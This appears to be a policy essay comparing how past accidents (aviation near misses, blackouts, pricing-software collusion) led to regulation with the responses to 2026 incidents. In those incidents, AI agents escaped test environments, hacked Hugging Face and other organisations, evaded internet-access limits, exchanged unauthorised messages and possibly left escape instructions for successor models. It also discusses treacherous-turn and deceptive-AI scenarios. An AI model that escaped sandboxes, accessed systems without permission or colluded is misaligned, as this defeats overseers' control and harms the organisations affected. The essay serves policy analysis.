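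German petrol stations provide the best field evidence. Since 2013 the country's competition authority has collected their price changes almost as they happen. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu used these records in a 2020 paper, which found the 28% rise in margins mentioned earlier. They had no list of stations that had adopted pricing software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often and how quickly each station altered its prices.

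Margins at stations without local competitors did not rise after adoption. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted the software. If the software had just been better at estimating demand, a station that adopted it alone should also have gained. The rise started about a year after both had adopted, which suggests that the programs needed time to learn. The 2024 journal version of the paper gives different percentages but shows the same pattern.

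The study gave officials little to prosecute, because competition law mainly forbids agreements, and two programs that learn separately from public prices may never make one. No German rule or court case aimed at this software appears to have followed.

US rental software led to a much stronger response. RealPage sells programs that recommend rents to landlords, and some of them used private data from competing landlords. The Justice Department examined RealPage's purchase of its largest rival in 2017 and let it go ahead. In October 2022 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation into the software, and tenants began suing within days. The Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024. San Francisco banned such software that year, and New York became the first state to ban it in October 2025. RealPage denied wrongdoing, but in November 2025 it agreed to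 a proposed settlement that would restrict its use of competitors' private data.

Estimates of the harm differ. Calder-Wang and Kim, two economists, estimated that coordination through the software added about $25 a month to the average affected rent. In 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated the increase at $70 a month, or $3.8 billion for all affected tenants in 2023. Calder-Wang and Kim also found that landlords using the software responded faster to the market and cut rents more readily when demand fell, so some of its effects helped tenants.

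An extra $25 a month in rent is $300 a year, which matters to a household, but tenants cannot see the overcharge in their bills. It took a journalist's article to draw attention to it, as a crash does in aviation. Lawyers also had an identifiable company, a flow of private data and landlords who had signed contracts, all of which fitted existing ideas about conspiracy. The petrol station case had none of these features, although the harm to customers was similar. Lawsuits may therefore reach agents that collude through a common supplier long before they reach agents that each learn to collude independently.

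### Why a near miss can reassure people

The Japanese near miss made one airline safer before it changed any international rule. Other near misses make people less careful. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University asked participants to judge the manager of an uncrewed space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story, but the mission succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure through luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed.

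In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover when a dangerous dust storm was likely. Those who learned that earlier drives in similar conditions had ended safely chose to drive much more often than the others, although both groups had the same estimate of the chance of damage. The earlier good luck seems to have made a known risk feel smaller.

Some reassurance is rational, as an invented example shows. A safety manager expects one dangerous encounter between aircraft every ten years. She considers it equally likely that 10% or 50% of such encounters end in a collision, so her average is 30% and the yearly risk is 0.1 × 30% = 3%. An encounter then happens without a collision. Her two estimates are no longer equally likely, because a safe outcome fits the lower one better:

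- The weight on the 10% estimate rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 64%.
- Her average falls to 0.64 × 10% + 0.36 × 50%, or about 24%.

But she may also learn from the encounter that such events are more common than she thought. If she now expects one every two years, the yearly risk is 0.5 × 24%, or 12%, four times her original estimate. Someone who considers only the safe ending will notice the fall from 30% to 24% but miss the larger change in how often she expects these events.

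People's response to a near miss also depends on how it is described. In later laboratory work with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that people took more precautions when they learned how close the harm had come, and fewer when they heard only that it had not happened. With Peter Madsen, they then studied 64 US airlines and found that the airlines improved after near misses with obvious signs of danger but learned little from those that seemed harmless.

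The experiments mostly measured individuals' choices in short exercises, so they are weak evidence about how a government with investigators and months to think would act. They are more relevant to staff who must decide quickly whether to continue. OpenAI's staff let a test continue after they saw agents exchanging messages without permission. Earlier episodes without visible damage may have reassured them, but the published records do not show whether that was the reason.

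### When an accident leads to an international agreement

Some failures cross borders, and a national rule then covers only part of the system. The newsletter The Option Space compared past crises and identified five conditions that make an international agreement more likely:

- a capable institution already exists
- the cause is clear
- the harm crosses borders
- governments' political interests are aligned
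- a workable solution is available

The clearest contrast is between two nuclear accidents. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 led to major reforms in the United States but no treaty. It released a negligible amount of radiation, and American regulators could repair the faults themselves. The Chernobyl explosion of 1986 spread fallout across Europe. Within five months, governments had negotiated two binding conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency, one on early warning and one on assistance. The Soviet Union was already a member, and the agency had nuclear experts and lawyers who could draft a treaty.

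In response to the Three Mile Island accident, the American nuclear industry created a body that inspected plants and compared their performance. That body became a model for a worldwide association formed after Chernobyl. An accident that produces no agreement can therefore still leave behind an institution that speeds up the response to the next one.

The 1987 ozone treaty also relied on earlier preparation. Scientists had warned in 1974 that common industrial chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, and industry resisted regulation for a decade. By the time researchers discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, a UN programme had already done preparatory work for negotiations and the manufacturer DuPont had developed profitable substitutes.

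The Überlingen collision met all five conditions. ICAO existed, flight recorders made the cause clear, several countries shared the loss, governments widely supported the change, and ICAO had written suitable guidance in 1997. But the list is hard to test because five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, so a few cases cannot show which conditions are necessary.

The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding plan. One reason may be that treaties on warning and assistance already existed, which left less to agree on. Cross-border problems also do not always need a treaty. After the 2003 blackout, one reliability council could write standards for both the United States and Canada.

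### Comparing the delays

Famous accidents are a biased sample because people remember those that changed something. Suppose 10 out of 100 accidents lead to new rules, and writers still discuss 80% of those 10 but only 20% of the other 90. Of the 26 accidents they discuss, 8 led to new rules, so the rate appears to be 31% when it is actually 10%. The Japanese near miss might be almost unknown outside aviation if the Überlingen collision had not followed it.

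The delays also depend on which event they are measured from. Binding electricity standards took effect less than four years after the 2003 blackout, but nearly 11 years after the western blackouts that prompted the original recommendation. Pricing software has no natural starting date.

Aviation and finance also had advantages that many settings for AI agents lack. The law already required flight recorders and independent investigations, and stock exchanges kept precise records and could stop trading. Even the German petrol study depended on data the government had started to collect before the software spread. Where different companies' agents meet on the open internet, investigators may have no common records and no operator to question, so these delays are probably closer to a best case than a typical one.

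| Case | Starting point | Time to a public diagnosis | Earliest official response | Broader response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese near miss | 31 January 2001 | 5 months (interim), 17 months (final) | ICAO's letter, 19 months | Worldwide rule, 34 months |
| Überlingen collision | 1 July 2002 | 22 months | ICAO's letter, 2 months | Worldwide rule, 17 months |
| North American blackout | 14 August 2003 | 3 months (interim), 8 months (final) | US law, 2 years | Binding standards, 3 years and 10 months |
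| Flash Crash | 6 May 2010 | 5 months, with causes still in dispute | Trading pauses, 5 weeks | Brokers' reports to a common audit trail, 10 years |
| German petrol pricing | Software spreads from 2017 | About 3 years, by economists | None known | None known |
| US rental software | ProPublica's article, October 2022 | The article itself | Federal lawsuit, 22 months | First state ban, 3 years |

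## What governments and companies did after the incidents of 2026

In the five months after AI agents attacked Hugging Face, the US Congress passed no law in response. Companies paused some of their work, the White House collected voluntary promises, and lawmakers held hearings and drafted bills. Nearly all of these measures concern one company's models at a time, so they would do little about a failure between different companies' agents.

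### What companies paused and what they resumed

OpenAI and Anthropic acted first because they could stop their own work without anyone's permission. On 18 August, four weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, it announced that it had paused the training that prepares its latest models for release. Axios reported that this pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Six days later, it began to release GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, so the pauses seem to have delayed OpenAI by weeks rather than months.

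Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August the company said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI went further in late September, when it paused training, testing and running its most capable models with tools. The Press Trust of India reported that it did so after an agent got around limits on its internet access during training. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. A few days later, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

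OpenAI's pause on tools was the closest any company came to a measure aimed at interactions between agents. Agents need tools to exchange files, post messages or break into servers, so they can do little to one another without them. But removing tools also stops most of agents' useful work, and OpenAI could remove them only from its own agents.

Neither company stopped releasing advanced models. Both said they meant to slow their work rather than halt it, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* on the Bulgarian news site Actualno. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November.

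In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the start of training for its next model to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera y Anthropic retrasa*, Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, planned to move more than 100 others, and had fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Amodei said the delay was not a response to any incident, and described the voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

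In one of these experiments, Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that the law Amodei proposes would require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is testing less than a quarter of the wait it wants for the whole industry. This fits the incentives described earlier, since a company that waits alone gives its rivals time to catch up.

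Investors did not seem to expect the six-week pause to do Anthropic much harm. The company had sold shares to the public for the first time that month, and Actualno reports that the price rose by 5% on the day of the announcement. This is weak evidence, because it covers only one day's trading after an unstable first week.

### Outside evaluators

The most promising voluntary commitment may be to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. Diario TI compares this arrangement to the supervision of banks. Amodei proposed it in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he argued that developers had to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. Anthropic committed to it without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

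In June, OpenAI's staff saw agents exchanging messages during the test and let it continue. An embedded evaluator with no stake in finishing the test might have helped by asking why it was still running. But the right to observe a test doesn't include the right to stop it, and an evaluator who reports only to the company's managers can do little if they disagree.

If evaluators from one organisation worked at both OpenAI and Google, they might also recognise that two unexplained events, one at each company, were parts of the same failure. They would need confidentiality agreements that let them compare what they saw, and companies that treat their models' reasoning as a trade secret might not agree to that.

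### The White House accord and the channel with China

On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as largely voluntary, with measures such as internal and external safety audits, though it leaves room for later regulation. The White House called the promises "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, replied that companies could choose to stop being morally bound, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

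The administration preferred voluntary measures before the attack as well. In early June Trump signed an order directing officials to develop a classified way to measure AI's hacking abilities and to design a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to advanced models. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) records that a Republican committee chairman praised the order at a hearing that week. The accord added outside auditors, but the incidents do not seem to have changed the administration's general approach.

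An auditor could have found several of OpenAI's weaknesses, such as the unclear authority to stop a test. However, an auditor who examines one company will not see how its agents behave with a competitor's agents unless the audit tests both.

On 25 September, after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, according to Axios. The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November. Of all the official responses, the channel has the clearest potential to work across organisations and borders. This would matter if American and Chinese companies' agents caused an accident together, because each government might hold only part of the evidence. The channel resembles the early-warning convention that followed Chernobyl, but so far it is a diplomatic arrangement rather than a treaty with duties to notify.

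### Questions that Congress could not force companies to answer

In August, 51 House Democrats signed letters asking OpenAI and Anthropic how their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic on their rogue AI*). These were the first questions from Congress, and the Democrats also called for hearings. OpenAI received 23 questions with a deadline of 24 August. One was whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). This was a good question about interaction, because an agent can influence another that starts work only after the first has finished. But the Democrats were in the minority and could not compel answers. Only the Republican Speaker could have put the companies' chief executives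 under oath.

A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September. Its chairman, the Republican Josh Hawley, had invited Altman, who declined. METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators that agents now do so much, so quickly, that people often cannot supervise them in detail, and that companies rely on other AI systems to watch them. He asked companies and the government to publish more about models' abilities, safeguards and incidents. Liu reports that Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research called the incidents "our warning shots". The hearing ended without agreement on next steps.

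Local politicians had more success in getting companies to appear. The New York City Council heard sworn testimony on 5 October from senior staff of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Only Meta had agreed to appear when the council threatened to issue subpoenas, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). SpaceXAI did not appear even after the council subpoenaed it. None of the witnesses could put a figure on the risk of a cataclysm, and the council's Speaker, Julie Menin, grew frustrated with their answers about who is liable when a model causes serious financial harm or death.

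On 2 December, two subcommittees of the House Oversight Committee held *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (2026), a hearing on cyber incidents involving AI. Democrats, who had won control of both chambers of Congress starting in January, promised investigations as well as new rules. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said companies cannot claim that their models are too strong or unpredictable to control "if they leave gaps in their own systems" (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*).

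More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that when an AI system malfunctions, the caucus plans to use its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to work out what happened and advise Congress. That could inform lawmakers quickly, but a caucus is an informal group with no legal power to demand records. If it relies on what companies volunteer, it could easily misread the evidence, as the outside investigators at OpenAI did at first.

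### The trade inquiry and the lawsuit

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, can demand records. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, so the incidents may not have prompted it, though they may have given investigators more to examine.

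In a private lawsuit over the Hugging Face incident, a legal group has asked a court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other organisations' systems without permission. If the group wins, the order would bind OpenAI immediately, whereas a new law could take years. The order would not cover harm caused by two agents that have permission to deal with each other.

### Bills before Congress

Lawmakers had started on federal AI rules before the attack. In early June Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft that would have blocked, or "preempted", state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The three Democrats who lead a House commission on AI rejected the draft the same day, saying in the *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026)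 that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment".

Trahan and Obernolte later co-authored the FRONTIER Act. By late November Trahan was rewriting it and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, the new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. It would also widen incident reporting and require companies to disclose their use of AI to build better AI with little human involvement, and to have that use audited.

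The new version is much stricter than the June draft, but the incidents may not be the reason. Democrats won the election between the two drafts, so Trahan needed less Republican support in the House. The wider reporting duty is the change the incidents most plausibly influenced, because several of them had stayed secret for months.

On 19 November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs linked the bill to the incidents, saying companies write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments". According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties, and let the government stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. States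 could adopt stronger protections. The sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text, so there was no bill to vote on yet.

Some lawmakers want more drastic action. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in late September, and both versions went to committee. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses people in most fields. It would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause development of advanced AI until the department was fully staffed and had written its rules. The pause would generally cover systems that took at least 10²⁵ computing operations to train.

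This bill would slow the arrival of more capable agents, but agents already on the market could apparently keep working and interacting. Companies also could not modify or fine-tune the covered systems during the pause. As described, that could stop a developer from retraining a released model after discovering that its agents collude. An exception for safety repairs would solve this problem.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would require AI companies to hold federal charters. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need one from Congress, renewed every ten years, and smaller ones would need one from a new federal authority. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) also lists a duty to identify and prevent systemic risks, which regulators could read as covering failures between companies' agents.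 However, the proposal is only a framework and does not define an "AI company", so it is unclear whether a retailer that runs purchasing agents would need a charter.

Other members want AI companies to keep a "kill switch" that can stop their systems after a breach. A switch would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could already have stopped its test at any time, but its staff did not realise the test was attacking anyone until a week after the attack had ended. A duty to watch for contact between agents, and to stop when nobody can explain it, would have addressed this failure to notice more directly.

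### What companies ask Congress for

OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation in September, according to Reuters. Google's representative told the New York City Council that the company supported a "comprehensive" federal framework. These statements matter because both companies would have to follow the rules, but they leave open how strict the rules should be.

Anthropic has made more detailed proposals. In the autumn it privately gave members of Congress a draft bill that would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans, accept regular outside reviews and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. But the bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). It turns a framework that Anthropic published in June into legal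 text, so the company had planned much of it before the attack.

Under this draft, the government could block a model only if all of these conditions held:

- the model poses a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people
- the harm would come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control
- the Department of Commerce persuades a federal judge in Washington to stop the model

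If trading agents caused a market crash by following their instructions, the crash would not meet the second condition, whatever its cost. The first condition is also hard to meet for a failure between agents, because officials would have to show that one particular model posed the risk.

In his November essay, Amodei asks for considerably more. He wants risk assessments whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally, mandatory outside testing, and power for regulators to block dangerous models before release. He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agreed with much of the essay but pointed out that the draft bill was the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted. He said the company "has to be judged on the basis of its actions" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls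 for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s*, 2026).

Bullock proposes a fair test, which is to write the bill the essay describes and see whether Anthropic supports it. Amodei has said that passing such a law will be one of his top priorities. Other critics doubt that the law would be enough. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably judge how dangerous a future model will be, so official approval could reassure the public without making the model safe. The danger from a group of agents would be even harder to judge, because it also depends on which other agents they meet.

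### What can pass

Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so a united Democratic party would need four Republicans. Trump, who has resisted anything that might hold the industry back, could then veto the bill. If everyone voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

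Congress can get around this by attaching AI rules to a bill that the president needs. In November a scandal over Nvidia's links with China strengthened an attempt to add limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Members of Congress had already introduced several bills on the subject, so they had text ready. Nobody had comparable text ready on failures between agents when the Hugging Face attack became public.

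Democrats also have to agree among themselves. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own authority. AP reports that lawmakers have not decided whether to override state laws or what to include in a final bill. After earlier accidents, regulators acted fastest where one body had authority over the whole system, so the dispute over committees could affect how quickly Congress acts.

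Unrelated accidents may add to the pressure. Late in the year a badly configured router stopped air traffic across the country, and other outages affected banks and Microsoft. Moira Bergin, who works for the Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee, said members felt pressure to respond "whatever the cause", according to MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act*. Congress could respond by funding computer security, which would help against agents that break into systems. But the outages give lawmakers no particular reason to think about agents that harm each other's owners without breaking in.

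States may act first. Fakti.bg's *Democrats prepare an artificial intelligence plan* reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has issued executive orders on AI and set up an expert commission, which proposes standards for safety testing, independent oversight and mandatory incident reports. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November. Until new laws take effect, developers' legal duties are mostly those adopted before the attack, including the EU rule under which OpenAI reported it.

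### Which measures reach beyond one company

This table gives the position in early December 2026:

| Measure | Does it bind? | Did the incidents prompt it? | Does it reach interactions between different organisations' agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses | No | Yes | No, only its own models |
| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait | No | Amodei says no incident prompted the delay | No, only its own models |
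| Embedded evaluators | No | Partly | Only if evaluators can compare companies |
| White House accord | No | Probably in part | No, auditors assess each company |
| US-China incident channel | No | Unclear | Possibly, if the two governments share evidence |
| FTC inquiry | It could lead to binding orders | No, it reportedly began earlier | Possibly, but it examines companies' conduct |
| Lawsuit against OpenAI | Only if the court grants an order | Yes | Only where OpenAI's agents enter systems without permission |
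| FRONTIER Act | Not yet, under revision | The work began earlier | Possibly, through incident reports |
| SAFE AI Act | Not yet, an outline | Yes, according to its sponsors | Possibly, through incident reports |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Not yet, in committee | Probably in part | No, it limits development |
| National AI Charter Act | Not yet, a framework | Unclear | Possibly, through the duty on systemic risks |
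| Anthropic's draft bill | Not yet, a private draft | Mostly planned in June | Barely, since it focuses on single models |

None of the measures clearly requires two companies to test their agents together, keep matching records or agree on who can stop a joint failure. This is partly because lawmakers are responding, sensibly, to the accident they saw in 2026. OpenAI ran every agent in the attack on Hugging Face, so rules for a single developer would have covered it.

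Incident reporting is the easiest measure to extend, because nearly every serious proposal already includes it. Drafters could require a company to name any outside agent involved in an incident and to keep its records of the exchange. This would add little work to a report, and no one would have to decide in advance which combinations of agents are dangerous. It would still miss the many firms that use agents without developing models, unless the duty extended to them.

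### Whether existing law is enough

Eric Burlison, a Republican from Missouri, told the December hearing that the United States already has laws against fraud, theft and unauthorised access to computers. He wanted to know where they fall short before Congress writes new ones. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the FTC who now works for the Abundance Institute, supported him. He argued that people had designed the test environments, issued the login credentials and supervised the runs, so courts can ask whether those people took reasonable care. White's *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* reports that the FTC can already investigate companies' data security under its general powers. If existing law gave developers too little reason to avoid catastrophe, Chilson would accept a clearly defined duty to reduce grave risks.

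Supporters of new rules reply that the main computer crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, does not fit. Prosecutors have to show that somebody intended to access a computer without authorisation, and in many of the 2026 cases no person asked the agents to break in. Hawley has suggested amending the Act to make developers criminally liable for their agents' hacking. He also wants them to face the same product liability as other manufacturers. "If you break it, you pay for it," he told the Senate hearing. He disagrees with much of his party, so the dispute is not simply between Republicans and Democrats.

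Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, instead wants Congress to require testing for dangerous hacking abilities before release, reporting of serious incidents, and access for independent evaluators. These duties would apply before anyone is harmed, unlike liability, which requires someone to have suffered harm and to prove who caused it.

Chilson's argument is persuasive for the Hugging Face attack, in which one company made all the important decisions. It is weaker when three companies each take reasonable care and their agents still cause a loss together. Google's representative in New York defended existing law by saying, "if it's illegal without AI, it's still illegal with AI." That principle works for hacking and fraud, but offers little against pricing agents that learn to match each other's prices without an agreement, as the German petrol stations'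 software seems to have done.

### How quickly rules go out of date

Burlison also asked what use a regulation would be if it took two or three years to develop and the technology had changed entirely by then. Recent experience supports his concern about delay. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, and the government has still not put it into practice. Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, told the December hearing that until the law is in force, information about incidents reaches the government only through "some soda straw".

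Leiserson came to the opposite conclusion to Burlison's and wants the law implemented and the gaps in reporting closed. Jacobs says her bill can adapt as the technology changes. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would let a government official adjust its computing threshold every year, and Amodei wants a qualified agency to set and revise the levels at which stricter safety standards apply. Each of these proposals would let Congress define the duty once and let specialists set the numbers.

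The objection is strongest against rules that name a particular test or amount of computing power. It is weaker against a duty to keep records of what agents send each other, which would suit today's agents and probably their successors. Like the trading pauses that followed the Flash Crash, this duty does not depend on any one explanation of what went wrong. But the records could become less useful if agents stopped communicating in a form that people can read.

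Phil Aroneanu, who runs Irreplaceable, a group that campaigns to halt frontier development, agrees with Burlison that Congress moves slowly. He told AP that a pause would give it time to write good laws. But a pause would itself need a law or an agreement among all the leading companies, so it cannot solve the problem of delay on its own.

### Competition with China

At the Senate hearing, Joni Ernst, a Republican from Iowa, said that China would not pause if the United States did. Gary Peters, a Democrat from Michigan, shared the concern and said policymakers were caught "between a rock and a hard place". Amodei makes a version of this argument against a full halt because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

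Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, doubted that China would let rogue agents disrupt its economy because, he said, its government tightly restricts the internet and social media. His argument is a good answer to the idea that any American safeguard would be one-sided. It is a weaker answer to Ernst, because China could control how companies deploy agents at home and still develop more capable models as fast as possible.

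Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told the New York City Council that AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend could itself become an adversary, and one day a more powerful one than China. If he is right, winning the AI race with China would not make the United States safe. Senators who think today's agents are mainly badly supervised software will find his argument less convincing.

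How much a measure hurts American companies in this competition depends on how much it slows development. A long pause in training could let a rival catch up. A two-page incident report or a shared record of messages between agents would barely slow a company that can restart its largest training run and release a new flagship model within a week. American firms also have their own reason to want agents that can deal safely with one another, because customers will not let agents they cannot trust handle purchasing or payments. Competition with China is therefore a serious reason not to halt development unilaterally, but it does little to justify rejecting most of the measures on interactions between agents that Congress has yet to consider.

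## The case for and against expecting a limited catastrophe to bring action

The incidents of 2026, none of which was a limited catastrophe, led to pauses, hearings and draft bills, but to almost nothing on failures between different companies' agents. Researchers have argued for years about whether a more serious accident would prompt more action. Most of them have in mind a single system that escapes human control, so their arguments only partly apply to failures between agents.

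### From "no fire alarm" to "warning shot"

Calling an AI accident a "warning shot" makes it sound easier to understand than it is. A gunner who fires a warning shot at sea misses on purpose, and the other crew knows who fired and can guess what he will do next. An AI accident may kill people, and no one sends it as a signal.

The debate began with the worry that no warning would come. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to get its way. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to react, and he expected no such signal for AI.

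By 2020 AI safety researchers were regularly discussing "warning shots" online, but they used the term for different events. Some included deception that researchers found in a laboratory, others required obvious harm from a system in use, and a few meant an AI system trying to seize power and failing. Researchers have reported many cases of deception in the laboratory but no failed attempts to seize power, so people who disagree about whether warning shots lead to action may be thinking of different events.

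### An accident as an opening for strong measures

The hopeful argument is that an accident could make governments more willing to act. They are reluctant to pay for protection against a danger that specialists describe but nobody has seen. After an accident, politicians no longer have to defend a forecast, and measures that looked extreme can become respectable.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei held a version of this view before the attack on Hugging Face. He thought much stronger action might become justified, but only with better evidence of concrete danger and enough detail to write workable rules. By November he was asking for binding law. This is only weak evidence that the attack persuaded him, because Anthropic had planned much of its draft bill by June.

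Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Will there be warning shots?*, describe how a minor AI disaster could produce a drastic response. They want the world to stop developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They compare such a disaster to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan organised the attacks, but the United States also overthrew the government of Iraq, because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. A minor AI disaster could similarly give politicians who already want to ban superintelligence an excuse to do so.

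The weakest premise in the hopeful argument is that strong measures would also suit the problem. The Iraq example counts against it, because the response had so little to do with the cause. If trading agents caused a crash tomorrow, the boldest proposal before Congress would be a pause on training advanced models, under which those agents could keep trading.

### How people could draw the wrong lesson

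Failures between agents are especially easy to misread. Suppose the ordering agents of three supermarket chains and two wholesalers react to one another until shops across a country run out of baby formula. One chain blames a software update, a wholesaler blames a late ship, and a minister blames panic buying. Each explanation is partly true. Months later, investigators show that the agents turned a small delay into a national shortage, but by then the shelves are full and most people have settled on one of the earlier explanations.

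Blaming one firm is simpler, and it was mostly fair after the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI ran every agent. But in the supermarket case, a regulator might fine the chain with the worst records and leave the other four companies' agents unchanged.

An accident could also strengthen the case for more AI. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon. Developers could respond that they must hurry to build better AI for defence. If the terrorist had tricked a model into helping, they could add that a smarter model would have noticed. Anthropic has already made a similar argument. After attackers used Claude in the 2025 cyberattack described earlier, it said that the same abilities make Claude crucial for defending computers.

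In a scenario Bostrom described in 2014, driverless vehicles and military drones cause accidents, and engineers find that smarter systems cause fewer. People reasonably conclude that more intelligence means more safety, and this stays true until a system is intelligent enough to deceive them.

Calling for more AI may sometimes be the right response, because better agents can reduce miscoordination. In Anthropic's turf-war experiment, the most advanced model made peace far more often than older ones. But more capable agents are a poor remedy for collusion, since more capable sellers may be better at keeping prices high. People who hear only that "AI agents failed" cannot tell which kind of failure it was, or whether smarter agents would help.

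Yudkowsky and Soares cite COVID-19 as evidence that even millions of deaths may not lead to the obvious precaution. Biosecurity experts had warned for years about laboratory leaks and research that deliberately makes viruses more dangerous. Scientists still disagree about whether a leak started the pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the possibility alone was reason enough to ban the riskiest experiments, yet in August 2025 such research continued in most of the world with few restrictions.

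COVID-19 is a good example of how uncertainty about a cause can weaken a response. It is less convincing as evidence that people ignore clear warnings, because nobody has established the cause of the pandemic. Governments also acted in other ways, including adopting a World Health Organization agreement on pandemics in May 2025. As with COVID-19, a failure between AI agents would probably have several plausible causes, and experts would disagree about them in public.

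### Whether the most dangerous systems would give a warning

Yudkowsky and Soares write that "superintelligences don't give warning shots." A system that could defeat humanity would have no reason to make a clumsy attempt first. Any accident that people survive would therefore come from a weaker system, and the conclusions they draw from it might apply only to weaker systems.

They also expect people to get used to bad behaviour, because early cases are rare, happen in artificial tests and are easy to explain away. By the time an AI system makes a more serious attempt, people will have heard similar stories before. Events in 2026 only partly support this. The wiki episode became public seven weeks after the Hugging Face attack and caused far less damage, but it still made international news, and OpenAI's disclosure policy followed soon after.

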